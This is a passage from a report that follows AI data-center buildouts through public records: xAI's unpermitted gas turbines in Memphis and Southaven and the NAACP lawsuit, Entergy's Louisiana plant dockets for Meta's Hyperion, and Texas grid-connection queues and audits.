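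The turbines did not need a permit under the exemption, but xAI's consultant still sent MDEQ updates as new ones arrived, giving the number of turbines and sometimes their total capacity in megawatts. Anyone who knew to request that correspondence could have followed the plant's growth without satellite images.

| Date | Site | Turbines present | Their capacity | Capacity with an air permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
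| 12 June 2024 | Memphis | 16 | 105.8 MW | None |
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | Over 420 MW | None |
| 1–2 July 2025 | Memphis | 24 to 26 | 386.5 MW | 247.5 MW |
| 10 September 2025 | Southaven | 18 | 400.5 MW | None |
| December 2025 | Southaven | 27 | At least 495 MW | None |
| 14 April 2026 | Southaven | 33 | Not stated | 1.2 GW, for other turbines |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Not stated | 1.2 GW, for other turbines |

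The 1.2 GW in the last two rows is for a permanent plant. MZX Tech applied for it on 22 August 2025, three weeks after construction of the temporary one began, and the state's permit board approved it on 10 March 2026. Its 41 turbines are to replace the temporary fleet (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). Reading the permit as a list of what was on site in March 2026 would have overestimated the capacity by more than a factor of two, the opposite of the mistake in Memphis.

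The application was still useful as a forecast because it showed in August 2025 that xAI wanted a large permanent plant in Southaven, more than a year before the plant was ready.

Estimates of capacity based on emissions can also be misleading. The permitted turbines in Memphis have potential NOx emissions of about 0.35 tons a year per megawatt. The permanent Southaven plant has the same ratio, with almost 425 tons for 1.2 GW, so an observer could have estimated its capacity fairly accurately from its emissions and the Memphis permit. But the 27 temporary turbines could emit 1,733 tons a year from 495 MW, or about 3.5 tons per megawatt. Applying the permitted ratio to them would give nearly 5 GW, about ten times their actual capacity. Much of the difference comes from pollution controls. According to the NAACP's brief, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines on site in April 2026 had appropriate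 ones.

Turbine counts also help check a company's claims. In late 2025 Musk described Colossus 2 as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. The turbines in Southaven could supply only about half a gigawatt at the time, so either the data center got a lot of power from elsewhere or the claim was premature.

### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. It asked the court to shut down the temporary plant until the companies had permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties for each day of violation. The NAACP also argues that MDEQ has no authority to exempt turbines that the Clean Air Act covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

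The plant kept expanding after the NAACP gave notice in February that it might sue. It had 27 turbines at the time, and an overhead image from 3 March showed the same number. An image from 14 April showed 33, and by the end of July there were 69.

In June the federal government moved to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that only the government can decide whether such suits go ahead and that the data center matters to national security. In its filings, the government said the Pentagon relies on a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, for intelligence and targeting, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. An air permit does not cover who uses a company's models, so the filings add some evidence on that question, but they do not show how much of Colossus 2, if any, does military work.

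Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it on 19 October, Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile sources, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that Brown held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. She reasoned, much as the Center did in Memphis, that the turbines are large and do not propel themselves while operating, according to Mississippi Today's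 *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*.

The ruling lets the case proceed but does not order xAI to turn anything off. Brown had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. MDEQ responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

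The NAACP and two local groups challenged the permanent plant's permit, but the state board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

### An unsettled federal position

The EPA issued new standards for gas turbines in January 2026, and commentators disagree about how they affect temporary ones. TechRadar reported that the rule closed the loophole and that all gas turbines now need permits, regardless of size or how long they stay. Mondaq's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards For New Stationary Combustion Turbines* notes that the rule created a category for temporary turbines. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality*, this category covers small and medium turbines that stay at one location for up to 24 months, and gives them relief from the full standards and the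 related construction permits.

Both accounts may be partly right. The rule treats portable turbines as stationary, which supports the Center's argument, but it also loosens the requirements for those that qualify as temporary. If that relief extends to construction permits, a developer could run turbines without one for twice as long as under the exemption xAI used. The size limit of 850 million BTU an hour would exclude very few of them. It corresponds to roughly 74 MW for a turbine as efficient as the smallest ones at Memphis, and trailer-mounted turbines are well below that.

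The EPA may go further and treat large generators at data centers as mobile sources. Its air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed on 31 March 2026 that the agency was considering this, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026). The agency does not appear to have adopted such a policy by early December. If it does, more gas plants could be built without air permits, although Brown's ruling suggests that the policy could be challenged in court.

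The permanent turbines in Southaven are late, and MDEQ has allowed xAI, now part of SpaceX and known as SpaceXAI, to run some of the temporary ones for five months beyond the original 12 months. Under an agreement with the state, all 69 temporary turbines are to be gone by July 2027, and until then the air permit will not match the machines on the site.

### Building before the water permits

Construction in Southaven also started before other permits were in place. SpaceXAI is building a $20 billion data center there called MACROHARDRR. Mississippi requires a permit before construction starts, to keep debris and chemicals out of nearby water. MZX Tech applied for permits in 2026, but MDEQ realized at a meeting in July that the company had already started work. Inspectors visited the next day and found that construction at the data center site seemed to have begun around the start of the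 year. The last such permit for that property had expired in 2023.

MDEQ sent notices of violation for two properties on 10 August. SpaceXAI disclosed in a securities filing on 22 October that the fines could reach $6.1 million, about two weeks before MDEQ released its records. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that is 244 days of violations at one site, or about four months at each of two. The filing therefore gave a rough indication of how long the company had been building, though MDEQ would not confirm the amount.

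## Utility commission cases and Meta's Louisiana data center

xAI built its own gas plant for Colossus 2. Meta is instead buying electricity for Hyperion, its AI data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, from the local utility, Entergy Louisiana. Entergy needs the state's consent to build power plants for a new customer, and it has asked for ten of them in two cases. Its filings gave outsiders the size and location of the plants roughly four years or more before they were due to run. The public versions leave out the customer's expected load, which would be a better guide to the size of the cluster.

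### Why Entergy has to ask

Entergy is a regulated monopoly, so its customers cannot switch suppliers if their bills rise. When the elected, five-member Louisiana Public Service Commission finds an investment prudent, Entergy has a legal right to recover the cost through those bills, according to WWNO's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026). Logan Burke, who runs the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, gave the radio station the example of the Little Gypsy plant. Entergy spent roughly $300 million converting it from gas to coal, abandoned the work and still recovered more than $200 million from customers.

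If a utility builds a plant for one very large customer and that customer leaves, the utility's other customers could end up paying for it. An order from 1983 therefore requires Entergy to show that a new plant serves the "public convenience and necessity". Another order, on market-based mechanisms, normally requires it to invite competing offers, in case another company could supply the power for less.

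The commission does not regulate Meta. According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*, Entergy's lawyers stressed in the first case that the commission was judging the power plants, not the data center. The docket includes details of the data center only where someone needs them to argue for or against the plants.

These dockets are still large. Entergy's first application included testimony from 11 witnesses and ran to more than 800 pages. The other parties then sent Entergy over 1,400 requests for information, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). The parties file sensitive documents twice, once in full under seal and once redacted for the public. The table shows what the public could read in the second case, based on testimony by Burgess (2026),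 an energy consultant who appeared for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group.

| Subject | Public version | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Date of full demand | Maximum demand and the schedule for reaching it |
| Power plants | Type, capacity, target date, estimated cost | Parts of the economic analysis |
| Power lines | Voltage, approximate length, target date | Cost of the lines the customer pays for |
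| Contract | 20-year term, minimum monthly charges | Size of the customer's upfront payment |
| Early power | The site needs some for construction and testing | When it starts |

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. One sentence in Burgess's testimony omits the total capacity of three proposed battery sites, but a table two pages later lists them at 200, 200 and 360 MW. The load factor (average demand as a share of maximum demand) is also missing, but Burgess calls it "very high for any load". Other material is confidential because it concerns critical energy infrastructure. The cover letter to Kunkel (2025), testimony from the first case, mentions two exhibits that contain such information.

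### Three plants for a "single customer"

Entergy opened the first case, docket U-37425, on 30 October 2024. Its title refers to "service to a single customer for a project in north Louisiana". Entergy wanted to build three 754 MW combined-cycle plants (2,262 MW in total), which burn gas in one turbine and use its exhaust heat to drive another. Two would be near the data center, and in February 2025 Entergy told the commission that the third would be at its Waterford site in Killona, in southeast Louisiana. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) estimated that the data center would draw about twice as much power as New Orleans.

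The customer was Laidley LLC, a Delaware company formed on 15 March 2024, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion*. Entergy refused to tell other parties who its officers were or where it was headquartered.

The date when Meta's name became public is harder to establish. The two groups' motion, filed on 5 March 2025, openly describes Laidley as a Meta subsidiary. Melanie Verzwyvelt, the administrative law judge, noted in her ruling that the testimony of Entergy's chief executive listed Meta as the parent. Entergy had not filed an updated version of that testimony, but she assumed the information was public because the motion mentioned it. The name was therefore probably in the sealed version from the start. It was public by 5 March 2025, and very likely earlier, since Entergy had already answered questions about jobs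 by referring the groups to Meta's website.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Laidley LLC formed |
| 30 October 2024 | Entergy applies for three plants |
| 5 March 2025 | Latest date by which Meta's name is public |
| 20 August 2025 | Commission approves the three plants |
| 25 March 2026 | Entergy applies for seven more |
| 12 August 2026 | Commission votes that Meta can keep its records |
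| 16 December 2026 | Vote due on the seven plants |
| Late 2028 and 2029 | First three plants due to start |
| March 2030 to June 2031 | Next seven plants due to start |
| September 2031 | Load of the second data center due to reach its maximum |

The application came roughly four years before the first plants were due, and Meta's name was public at least three and a half years before they were due.

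Entergy told the groups that the load and the schedule had come from its customer, Laidley, and that it had no documents, analyses or studies to support the amount of power Laidley wanted. Laidley asked for more power after Entergy filed the application. The docket is therefore good evidence of what Meta told Entergy, but Entergy had not checked whether Meta needed that much power.

The commission approved a settlement on 20 August 2025, less than ten months after the application. Commission staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association had signed it, but the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists had not. The settlement approves the plants and exempts them from competitive bidding. It explicitly does not approve Entergy's contract with Laidley, but the commission can review that contract later, as the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) explained before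 the vote.

The settlement also requires Entergy to send commission staff quarterly construction reports and to notify the commission if a plant will be late. According to Burgess, the May 2026 report put the cost of the plants and power lines at $4.42 billion, up from $3.96 billion. An outside monitor would learn more from the annual reports on Laidley's electricity use, which would give a good idea of how much of the cluster was running. But those reports go only to commission staff and their delegates, and the settlement requires them to stay confidential.

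### The change of owner in 2025

Biz New Orleans' *Earthjustice Files Motion on Meta Data Center Deal* reports on a motion the two groups filed in January 2026, which said that Hyperion changed ownership on the day the commission approved the plants. By their account, Meta moved 80% of the data center complex into a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, the asset manager that also owns part of the Abilene project, for roughly $3 billion. The joint venture, called Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion for construction. The groups said that the deal lets Meta leave after four years and asked the commission to investigate whether Entergy had known about the deal before the vote.

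Leaving the buildings is separate from ending the electricity contract. If Laidley ends the contract, it owes Entergy a termination fee, and Entergy has agreed to obtain guarantees from the parent company. The groups' concern is still reasonable, because the parties agreed on these protections in July 2025, before the change of ownership, and the new arrangement may make an early exit more likely.

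The docket's information about who owned the data center was out of date as soon as the commission voted. Its information about the electricity customer was still correct, and the customer is a better clue than the owner to who will use the computers.

### Seven more plants

On 25 March 2026 Entergy applied for seven more plants in docket U-37882. The legal notice that Entergy Louisiana (2026) placed in a local newspaper says only that they are for a new customer with "a facility in northeast Louisiana". It does not mention Meta, a data center or any number of megawatts. It lists an office in Baton Rouge where readers can see the application.

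The docket itself is much more informative. The customer is Evest LLC, another Meta subsidiary, which plans to build next to Laidley's site. Burgess's public testimony lists the plants:

| Plants | Capacity | Target date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richland Units 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | March 2030 | $3.49 billion |
| Richland Units 3 and 4 | 1,508 MW | October 2030 | $3.62 billion |
| Pointe Coupee Units 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | December 2030 | $5.80 billion, including Unit 3 |
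| Pointe Coupee Unit 3 | 754 MW | June 2031 | See above |

Richland Units 1 and 2 are separate from the two plants that the commission approved for Richland Parish in 2025, so the total is ten plants, not eight. WWNO puts the cost of the new plan at $21.37 billion, including batteries, power lines and other expenses.

The target dates may slip. Burgess considers the schedule risky because Entergy would be building several plants at once, and he recommends that the commission approve only the first two for now. The dates also don't show when the computers will start, because both data centers will get some grid power for construction and testing before their plants are ready. The public testimony omits the dates for Evest.

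Even so, this is stronger evidence of a real project than an air permit that a developer obtained without a tenant. Evest has signed a 20-year contract with minimum monthly charges that are meant to cover all of the plants' fixed costs. It would owe those charges even if it used less power than planned.

### Why 7,540 MW is not the load

Ten plants of 754 MW have a combined capacity of 7,540 MW. This may differ from the facility power of the two data centers, because a utility has several reasons to build more or less than one customer's load.

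A utility may build more capacity than a new customer needs because plants break down and need maintenance, and because the regional grid operator, MISO, requires utilities to have a reserve above their expected peak demand. It may build less because the customer can also draw on the utility's existing plants and on power it buys from others. The settlement in the first case mentions purchased capacity for Laidley, and Entergy also planned to add 1,500 MW of solar power, possibly with batteries. The gas plants are "system resources", which means they supply all of Entergy's customers, and four of the ten would be outside Richland Parish.

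The hearing of 29 July 2026 produced some figures for the load. WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* reports that the planned campus had grown from roughly 2,600 MW to as much as 7.5 GW. The lower figure is about 15% more than the capacity of the first three plants:

2,600 MW ÷ 2,262 MW = 1.15

If the same ratio applied to all ten plants, the load would be about 8.7 GW. If Entergy instead wanted the plants to cover the whole load plus a 15% reserve (an assumed figure), the load would be about 6.6 GW. The 7.5 GW from the hearing is within this range, but it is also almost exactly the capacity of the ten plants. Someone may have added up the plants' capacities and presented the total as the size of the campus, in which case the 7.5 GW figure isn't independent evidence of the load. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the project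 would reach 5 GW.

Zuckerberg's announcement came a month before the commission voted on the first three plants, which together had less than half that capacity. The application covered one phase of a larger project, as did the first air permits at Abilene.

### The fight over Meta's records

The Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists first tried to get Meta's own figures in 2025, by asking Verzwyvelt to make Meta and Laidley parties to the case. She refused that April, ruling that the commission could decide on Entergy's request without them and that gaps in the evidence were not a sufficient reason to force them to join. The groups admitted that they had not tried a subpoena.

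In the second case, they subpoenaed Meta on 30 June 2026 for records to support its figures on investment, jobs and electricity needs. Verzwyvelt granted part of the request on 10 July and gave Meta ten days to produce documents that included its load calculations. Meta obtained a stay and asked the commissioners to reverse her order. At the end of July she declined to reconsider it and referred the dispute to the commissioners. On 12 August they voted 3 to 1 for Meta, with Davante Lewis opposed, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*.

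Meta argued that the records were trade secrets and that disclosure would cause it irreparable injury in a highly competitive industry. This is plausible, because a load calculation might show how many chips Meta expects to install and when, which a rival could not learn from a list of gas plants. Meta also pointed out that it was not a party to the case and that the groups could question Entergy instead. Entergy has to prove the plants are needed, and the commission can refuse to approve them if the evidence is too weak.

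The groups replied that questioning Entergy was pointless because it didn't have the answers. Their lawyer, Susan Stevens Miller of the environmental law group Earthjustice, said Entergy had effectively conceded it "just took" Meta's numbers. In her view, perhaps only two of the ten plants are justified, but nobody can tell without the calculations. Burgess found that Entergy had not studied what would happen to other customers if the load was lower than planned. Entergy told him it remained confident in Meta's figures.

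After correcting a spreadsheet mistake, Entergy estimated that other customers would benefit by $1.97 billion over 20 years, or by $991 million if Evest does not renew its contract. Burgess calculated that a 3.5% rise in costs or fall in revenue could eliminate the smaller benefit. Minimum charges and a later adjustment for actual construction costs give other customers some protection, but he thinks they leave gaps.

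Lewis worried about precedent because he expects other data center developers to demand whatever terms Meta gets. Muller (2026), in *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected*, reported that several officials, including Governor Jeff Landry, had signed nondisclosure agreements about the project.

The groups have the better argument on whether the commissioners needed the calculations, because the case for the plants depends on a number that Entergy cannot explain. Meta's concern about rivals is a reason to limit who sees the records, and the docket's "attorneys' eyes only" category already allows that by restricting documents to lawyers and expert witnesses who sign nondisclosure agreements. An expert could have checked the load under those terms, though each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. An outside monitor would have gained very little, since the public version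 would presumably have left out the same numbers.

### Louisiana's fast-track rule

In September 2025 Landry ordered state agencies to speed up approvals for large employers, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *New Data Center Pathway Approved At Residents’ Expense*. The commission responded on 17 December with the Lightning Directive, which passed 4 to 1. Its text is in the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from December 17, 2025 Open Session* (2025). A utility can skip the market-based mechanisms order, and with it competitive bidding, if it shows that:

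- it has a signed contract with a new or expanding customer whose service is to begin within five years of the application
- it would otherwise lack the energy or capacity to serve that customer on time
- the state's economic development secretary has confirmed the customer's interest in a letter
- the contract lasts at least 15 years and can be renewed
- the customer's fixed payments cover at least half of the fixed costs of the new capacity during the contract

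The directive also sets a goal of a vote within eight months. The commission can still reject a plant, and other parties can still take part in the case.

Bidding can take up to a year, according to a speaker at a conference held by the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026). A request for offers could have shown outsiders how much power Entergy was looking for before it chose its plants. The directive requires the utility to give 60 days' notice of an application, but only to the commission's lawyer.

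Entergy also asked that the judge compile the evidence without making the recommendation that normally guides the commissioners before they vote. It wanted the vote in November. In April 2026 the commission voted 4 to 1 to expedite the review but set the decision for December, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal*.

The change from the first case was smaller than it might seem, because the commission had exempted those three plants from bidding too and appears to have voted on them without a final recommendation from the judge. Eric Skrmetta, now the commission's chairman, called the directive the same policy with "racing stripes", according to WWNO's *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines* (2026). But in the first case Entergy had to show good cause for an exemption on the particular facts, while the directive exempts any utility that meets the five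 conditions. The seven plants would also have more than twice the capacity of the first three, and the commission is due to decide on them about a month faster.

### The challenge to the December vote

Dustin McAnn, a cattle farmer in LaSalle Parish, learned in August 2026 that Entergy might run a power line across his pasture when he found a survey stake in front of his barn. The line would carry power almost 80 miles north to Meta's data center. Entergy had filed its application more than four months earlier, but people with no reason to check the docket would not have learned about the line from it. McAnn founded a landowners' group, which sued the commission with two other organizations on 9 November.

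They argue that the directive is invalid because the commission adopted it without telling the public. The only notice was an agenda item that read "Directive on Commission's Lightning Initiative", and no such initiative existed at the time. Lewis said commissioners received the text minutes before they voted. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Constitutionality of the PSC’s Lightning Directive* (2026), a letter asking the commission to withdraw the directive, cites a 1977 Louisiana Supreme Court decision. The court held that the commission must give notice of a rule change and a reasonable opportunity to comment, and that a change made without both has no effect.

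The commission declined to comment on the lawsuit. Jean-Paul Coussan, who proposed the directive, had said at the meeting that it did not limit anyone's ability to take part in a case. Members of the public spoke before the vote, and an industrial customers' group had submitted edits days earlier. Some people therefore knew about the directive in advance, but this does little for the commission's defense if everyone else had only the agenda.

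Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, reported on 2 December that the plaintiffs had asked a judge to stop the 16 December vote on the seven plants. A victory might only delay the plants, because Entergy also requested a good-cause exemption in its application, of the kind the commission granted in 2025. The commission could therefore still approve the plants without bidding if a court strikes down the directive.

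## Grid connection requests and power purchase agreements

A new power plant and a new data center both need permission to connect to the grid, but outsiders can learn much more about the plant. Entergy's gas plants for Meta must go through the interconnection queue of the regional grid operator, MISO, which publishes its list of projects. Meta's request for power went to Entergy and became partly public only through the commission cases.

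### Two kinds of queue

A company that wants to build a power plant applies to the grid operator for a connection. Under the standard procedures of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the operator posts each request with its county, capacity, technology, planned start date and status, but withholds the applicant's name until there is a signed connection agreement. MISO and PJM publish such lists. So does ERCOT, although FERC has no authority over connections to the Texas grid, as Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT the structural advantage for data center power* explains. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* counted 72 new projects totaling 7.96 GW across the country in two weeks. Eight of them, totaling 3.40 GW, were in MISO, and the newsletter attributed much of that capacity to subsidiaries of Entergy and Duke Energy.

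A large electricity customer normally applies to its local utility instead, and the public sees a total at best.

| Grid operator | New power plants | New large customers |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | List of individual projects | Monthly totals for sites of 75 MW or more |
| PJM | List of individual projects | Expected growth by utility area, for the load forecast |
| MISO | List of individual projects | No full list, but some announcements and requests for new power lines |

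Epoch AI lists the new loads that MISO reported in 2024 among its sources, because many of those loads are large data centers.

In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT must publish a monthly report on large loads, but its rules treat the details of each request as the customer's property and therefore confidential (ERCOT, 2025). The rule's text, in ERCOT's *Board Report* (2025), allows the monthly report to break down loads by size range, status and whether they share a site with a generator. ERCOT should have at least five customers of a given type before it publishes a figure for them. Google (2025), which builds AI data centers, had asked for totals by region, utility, type of load and desired start year. Those totals would show a developer which parts of the grid are crowded without identifying the rivals there.

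### How a request moves through ERCOT

ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the procedure as it stood before the changes of 2026:

1. The customer applies to the transmission utility, pays a fee and submits a load commissioning plan. The plan gives the peak demand and the dates of each step on the way to it.
2. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the load. The study has to include nearby loads that have already signed agreements and paid their security.
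3. ERCOT reviews the studies and confirms how much power the grid can deliver by the requested date.
4. The customer signs the agreements, posts financial security and tells the utility to start building. If it has not done so within 180 days, ERCOT can begin to cancel the project.
5. ERCOT runs its last checks and approves the site to draw power.

The load commissioning plan would show an outsider the size of a cluster more directly than a list of generators. It also limits the customer, since the utility has to notify ERCOT if demand goes above the agreed level. ERCOT knows the type of load as well, and a change of type, such as from a data center to a hydrogen plant, may require a new study. The monthly report does not include any of these details for individual projects.

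The grid operators PJM and MISO both study proposed power plants in groups, and developers must put down more money as the studies advance or leave the queue.

### Why the totals are so high

The total for Texas has grown more than twelvefold in four years.

| Date | Large-load requests in ERCOT |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| October 2025 | Over 200 GW |
| March 2026 | About 410 GW |
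| June 2026 | 438 GW |
| August 2026 | About 474 GW |

The figures for 2022 and March 2026 come from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial site that compiles ERCOT's monthly slides. Henry dates the total of just over 200 GW to October 2026, but this must be a misprint for 2025, since the queue was already twice that size by spring 2026. Much of the jump in March came from a single update, in which ERCOT added 137 submissions totaling around 140 GW, or about 1 GW each.

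*Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) puts the record peak demand on the Texas grid at a little over 90 GW. *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW of it from large loads, but that ERCOT considers the forecast wrong. Kern quotes Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, as saying on a podcast that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Joshua Rhodes, a research scientist at the University of Texas, told KERA News for *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026) that he had not believed the numbers for two years.

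Texas Public Radio reports that an applicant only had to fill out an information form to join ERCOT's large load queue, so speculators could claim a place without land, money or a tenant. Real developers had a reason to apply several times, to see which utility offered power first. If a company wants one 1 GW data center and applies at five sites, the queue grows by 5 GW, of which at least 4 GW will never be built. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that industry experts suspect the largest AI companies of filing duplicate requests like these.

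Speculative requests also slow down real ones. Each new project near a site can change the results of a study already under way, and the utility may have to start the study again. These delays give developers another reason to apply early, which adds more requests.

### From queued to expected gigawatts

ERCOT's report for April 2026 had a total of 445.8 GW through 2033, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. This is slightly above the June figure, so some projects may have dropped out, or the two totals may cover different years. The report divides the total by stage, which allows a rough estimate:

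expected capacity = sum over all stages of (queued capacity × share that developers will build)

The shares below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Stage in April 2026 | Queued | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Agreements and security in place | 22 GW | 40% | 60% | 80% |
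| Approved but not operating | 3.2 GW | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected capacity | | 25 GW | 46 GW | 87 GW |

The middle case is about a tenth of the queue. In the high case, the projects without studies contribute 32 GW, more than the whole low estimate. These are also the projects ERCOT knows least about. ERCOT's Jeff Billo warned that in many cases the grid operator has only minimal information, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

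ERCOT's queue held 38.1 GW in September 2022, and by April 2026 ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW in operation. Even if all of that came from the 2022 requests, only about 15% of the queued capacity was operating after three and a half years. According to ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026), the operating figure is the sum of the highest demand each site has reached so far. Some sites are still growing, so the eventual share could be higher.

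About 40 GW of the middle estimate is not yet running. If data centers account for 90% of that, as they do of the requests, they would draw 36 GW, as much as 30 campuses the size of Abilene. An outsider could not tell from the report how many of these data centers would be AI clusters, or whose clusters they would be.

### When applicants have to pay

A queue of grid connection requests can shrink quickly when the terms become stricter. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023, and requests built up to around 30 GW. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved new terms for data centers above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years including a ramp-up period. They must also prove that they can afford it and pay a fee if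 they leave early. When AEP Ohio asked developers to apply again under these terms, it received requests for about 13 GW.

The drop of more than half suggests that many of the original requests were speculative, though some developers may have moved real projects to places with easier terms. An applicant that accepts such a commitment probably has a tenant or expects one soon, so a gigawatt in the new queue is much better evidence than one in the old queue.

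Texas adopted its own rules in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law. Large customers have to prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They also have to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. This should help planners remove double counting within the state, but it won't reveal duplicate requests in other states. The disclosures go to utilities and regulators, so outsiders will mostly benefit through more accurate totals.

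The law also sets a $100,000 fee, which should deter casual applicants, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. That seems optimistic for large projects. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the fee is trivial even for a speculator who hopes to sell a place in the queue. The financial security could matter more. The state commission has proposed $50,000 per megawatt, according to the anonymous Compute Law Blog, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. That is less than 0.2% of the construction cost, so an AI company would hardly notice it, but a developer with no tenant might struggle to raise it.

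ERCOT is also changing the order in which it studies projects. On 18 June 2026 the state commission approved a process that evaluates loads above 75 MW in batches, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*. The first batch, called Batch Zero, is for projects that already have land and financing. Utilities have started to tell investors how much of their queue might qualify. Walton (2026) reported in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, the Houston utility, gave a figure of 14 GW in July. One utility's total for advanced projects is more useful than a statewide total for all projects.

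### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026, with about 474 GW in the queue, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection and barred new approvals until it was complete. One reason he gave in his letter was that some data centers had failed to answer a state survey on their water and power use (Abbott, 2026).

*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists questions that go well beyond the usual connection request, covering projected annual and peak electricity use, on-site generation, cooling technology, tax incentives, and the "ownership and controlling interests in the project". Complete answers would give ERCOT most of what an observer wants to know about each site, although the named owner may not be the tenant.

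Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to compare developers' answers with what they had attested earlier in the year. A project that gave materially false information or did not reply would lose its place in Batch Zero. ERCOT also planned to question sites between 25 and 75 MW, which have a combined demand of about 8.8 GW and fall below the threshold for the monthly report.

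The directive did not stop developers from building, according to the law firm, but the pause delayed Batch Zero and made its 9 April 2027 deadline for study results uncertain. In September Abbott extended the pause to air permits and other environmental approvals, which resumed in mid-November.

Gibson Dunn's account also suggests that few projects are close to drawing power. ERCOT assesses grid stability each quarter before it lets new loads connect. It expected six large loads in the August assessment and thought up to 17 might be eligible in November, out of hundreds of projects in the queue.

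By 5 November, 93% of 465 projects had responded, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT is due to report its findings on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. ERCOT has said the responses allow a "statistically meaningful analysis", so the public report may well give totals rather than list owners. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised a pause of her own.

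### Federal rules

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider rules for customers above 20 MW that connect directly to the transmission grid. His proposal would subject them to some of the same requirements as generators in the connection queue, including deposits and penalties for withdrawing. FERC has since issued orders to the regional grid operators.

These rules could make the totals outside Texas more reliable. PJM's new registry, for example, should make it easier to notice when one project has applied to two utilities in the region. But the better information that grid planners get may not become public. FERC could also require a project's location and size to be posted while keeping the applicant anonymous, as its procedures for generators do.

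### Power purchase agreements

A developer that has found a site still has to buy electricity, and the seller may reveal more about the deal than the buyer does. A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator. Some PPAs involve physical supply to a data center, through a private line or the grid. Others are purely financial. In a financial PPA, the generator sells its electricity on the local market and settles the difference from an agreed price with the buyer:

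payment to the buyer = (market price − agreed price) × electricity generated

If the agreed price is $60 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $50, the buyer pays the generator $10 for each megawatt-hour. If the market price rises to $75, the generator pays the buyer $15. The buyer's data centers get their electricity separately and can be in another state, so the contract's megawatts are not evidence of a cluster's size or location.

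Many deals fall between these two types. The plant keeps supplying the grid, and the buyer uses the contract to match its consumption in the region.

| Date announced | Seller and source | Buyer | Capacity | What it shows about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
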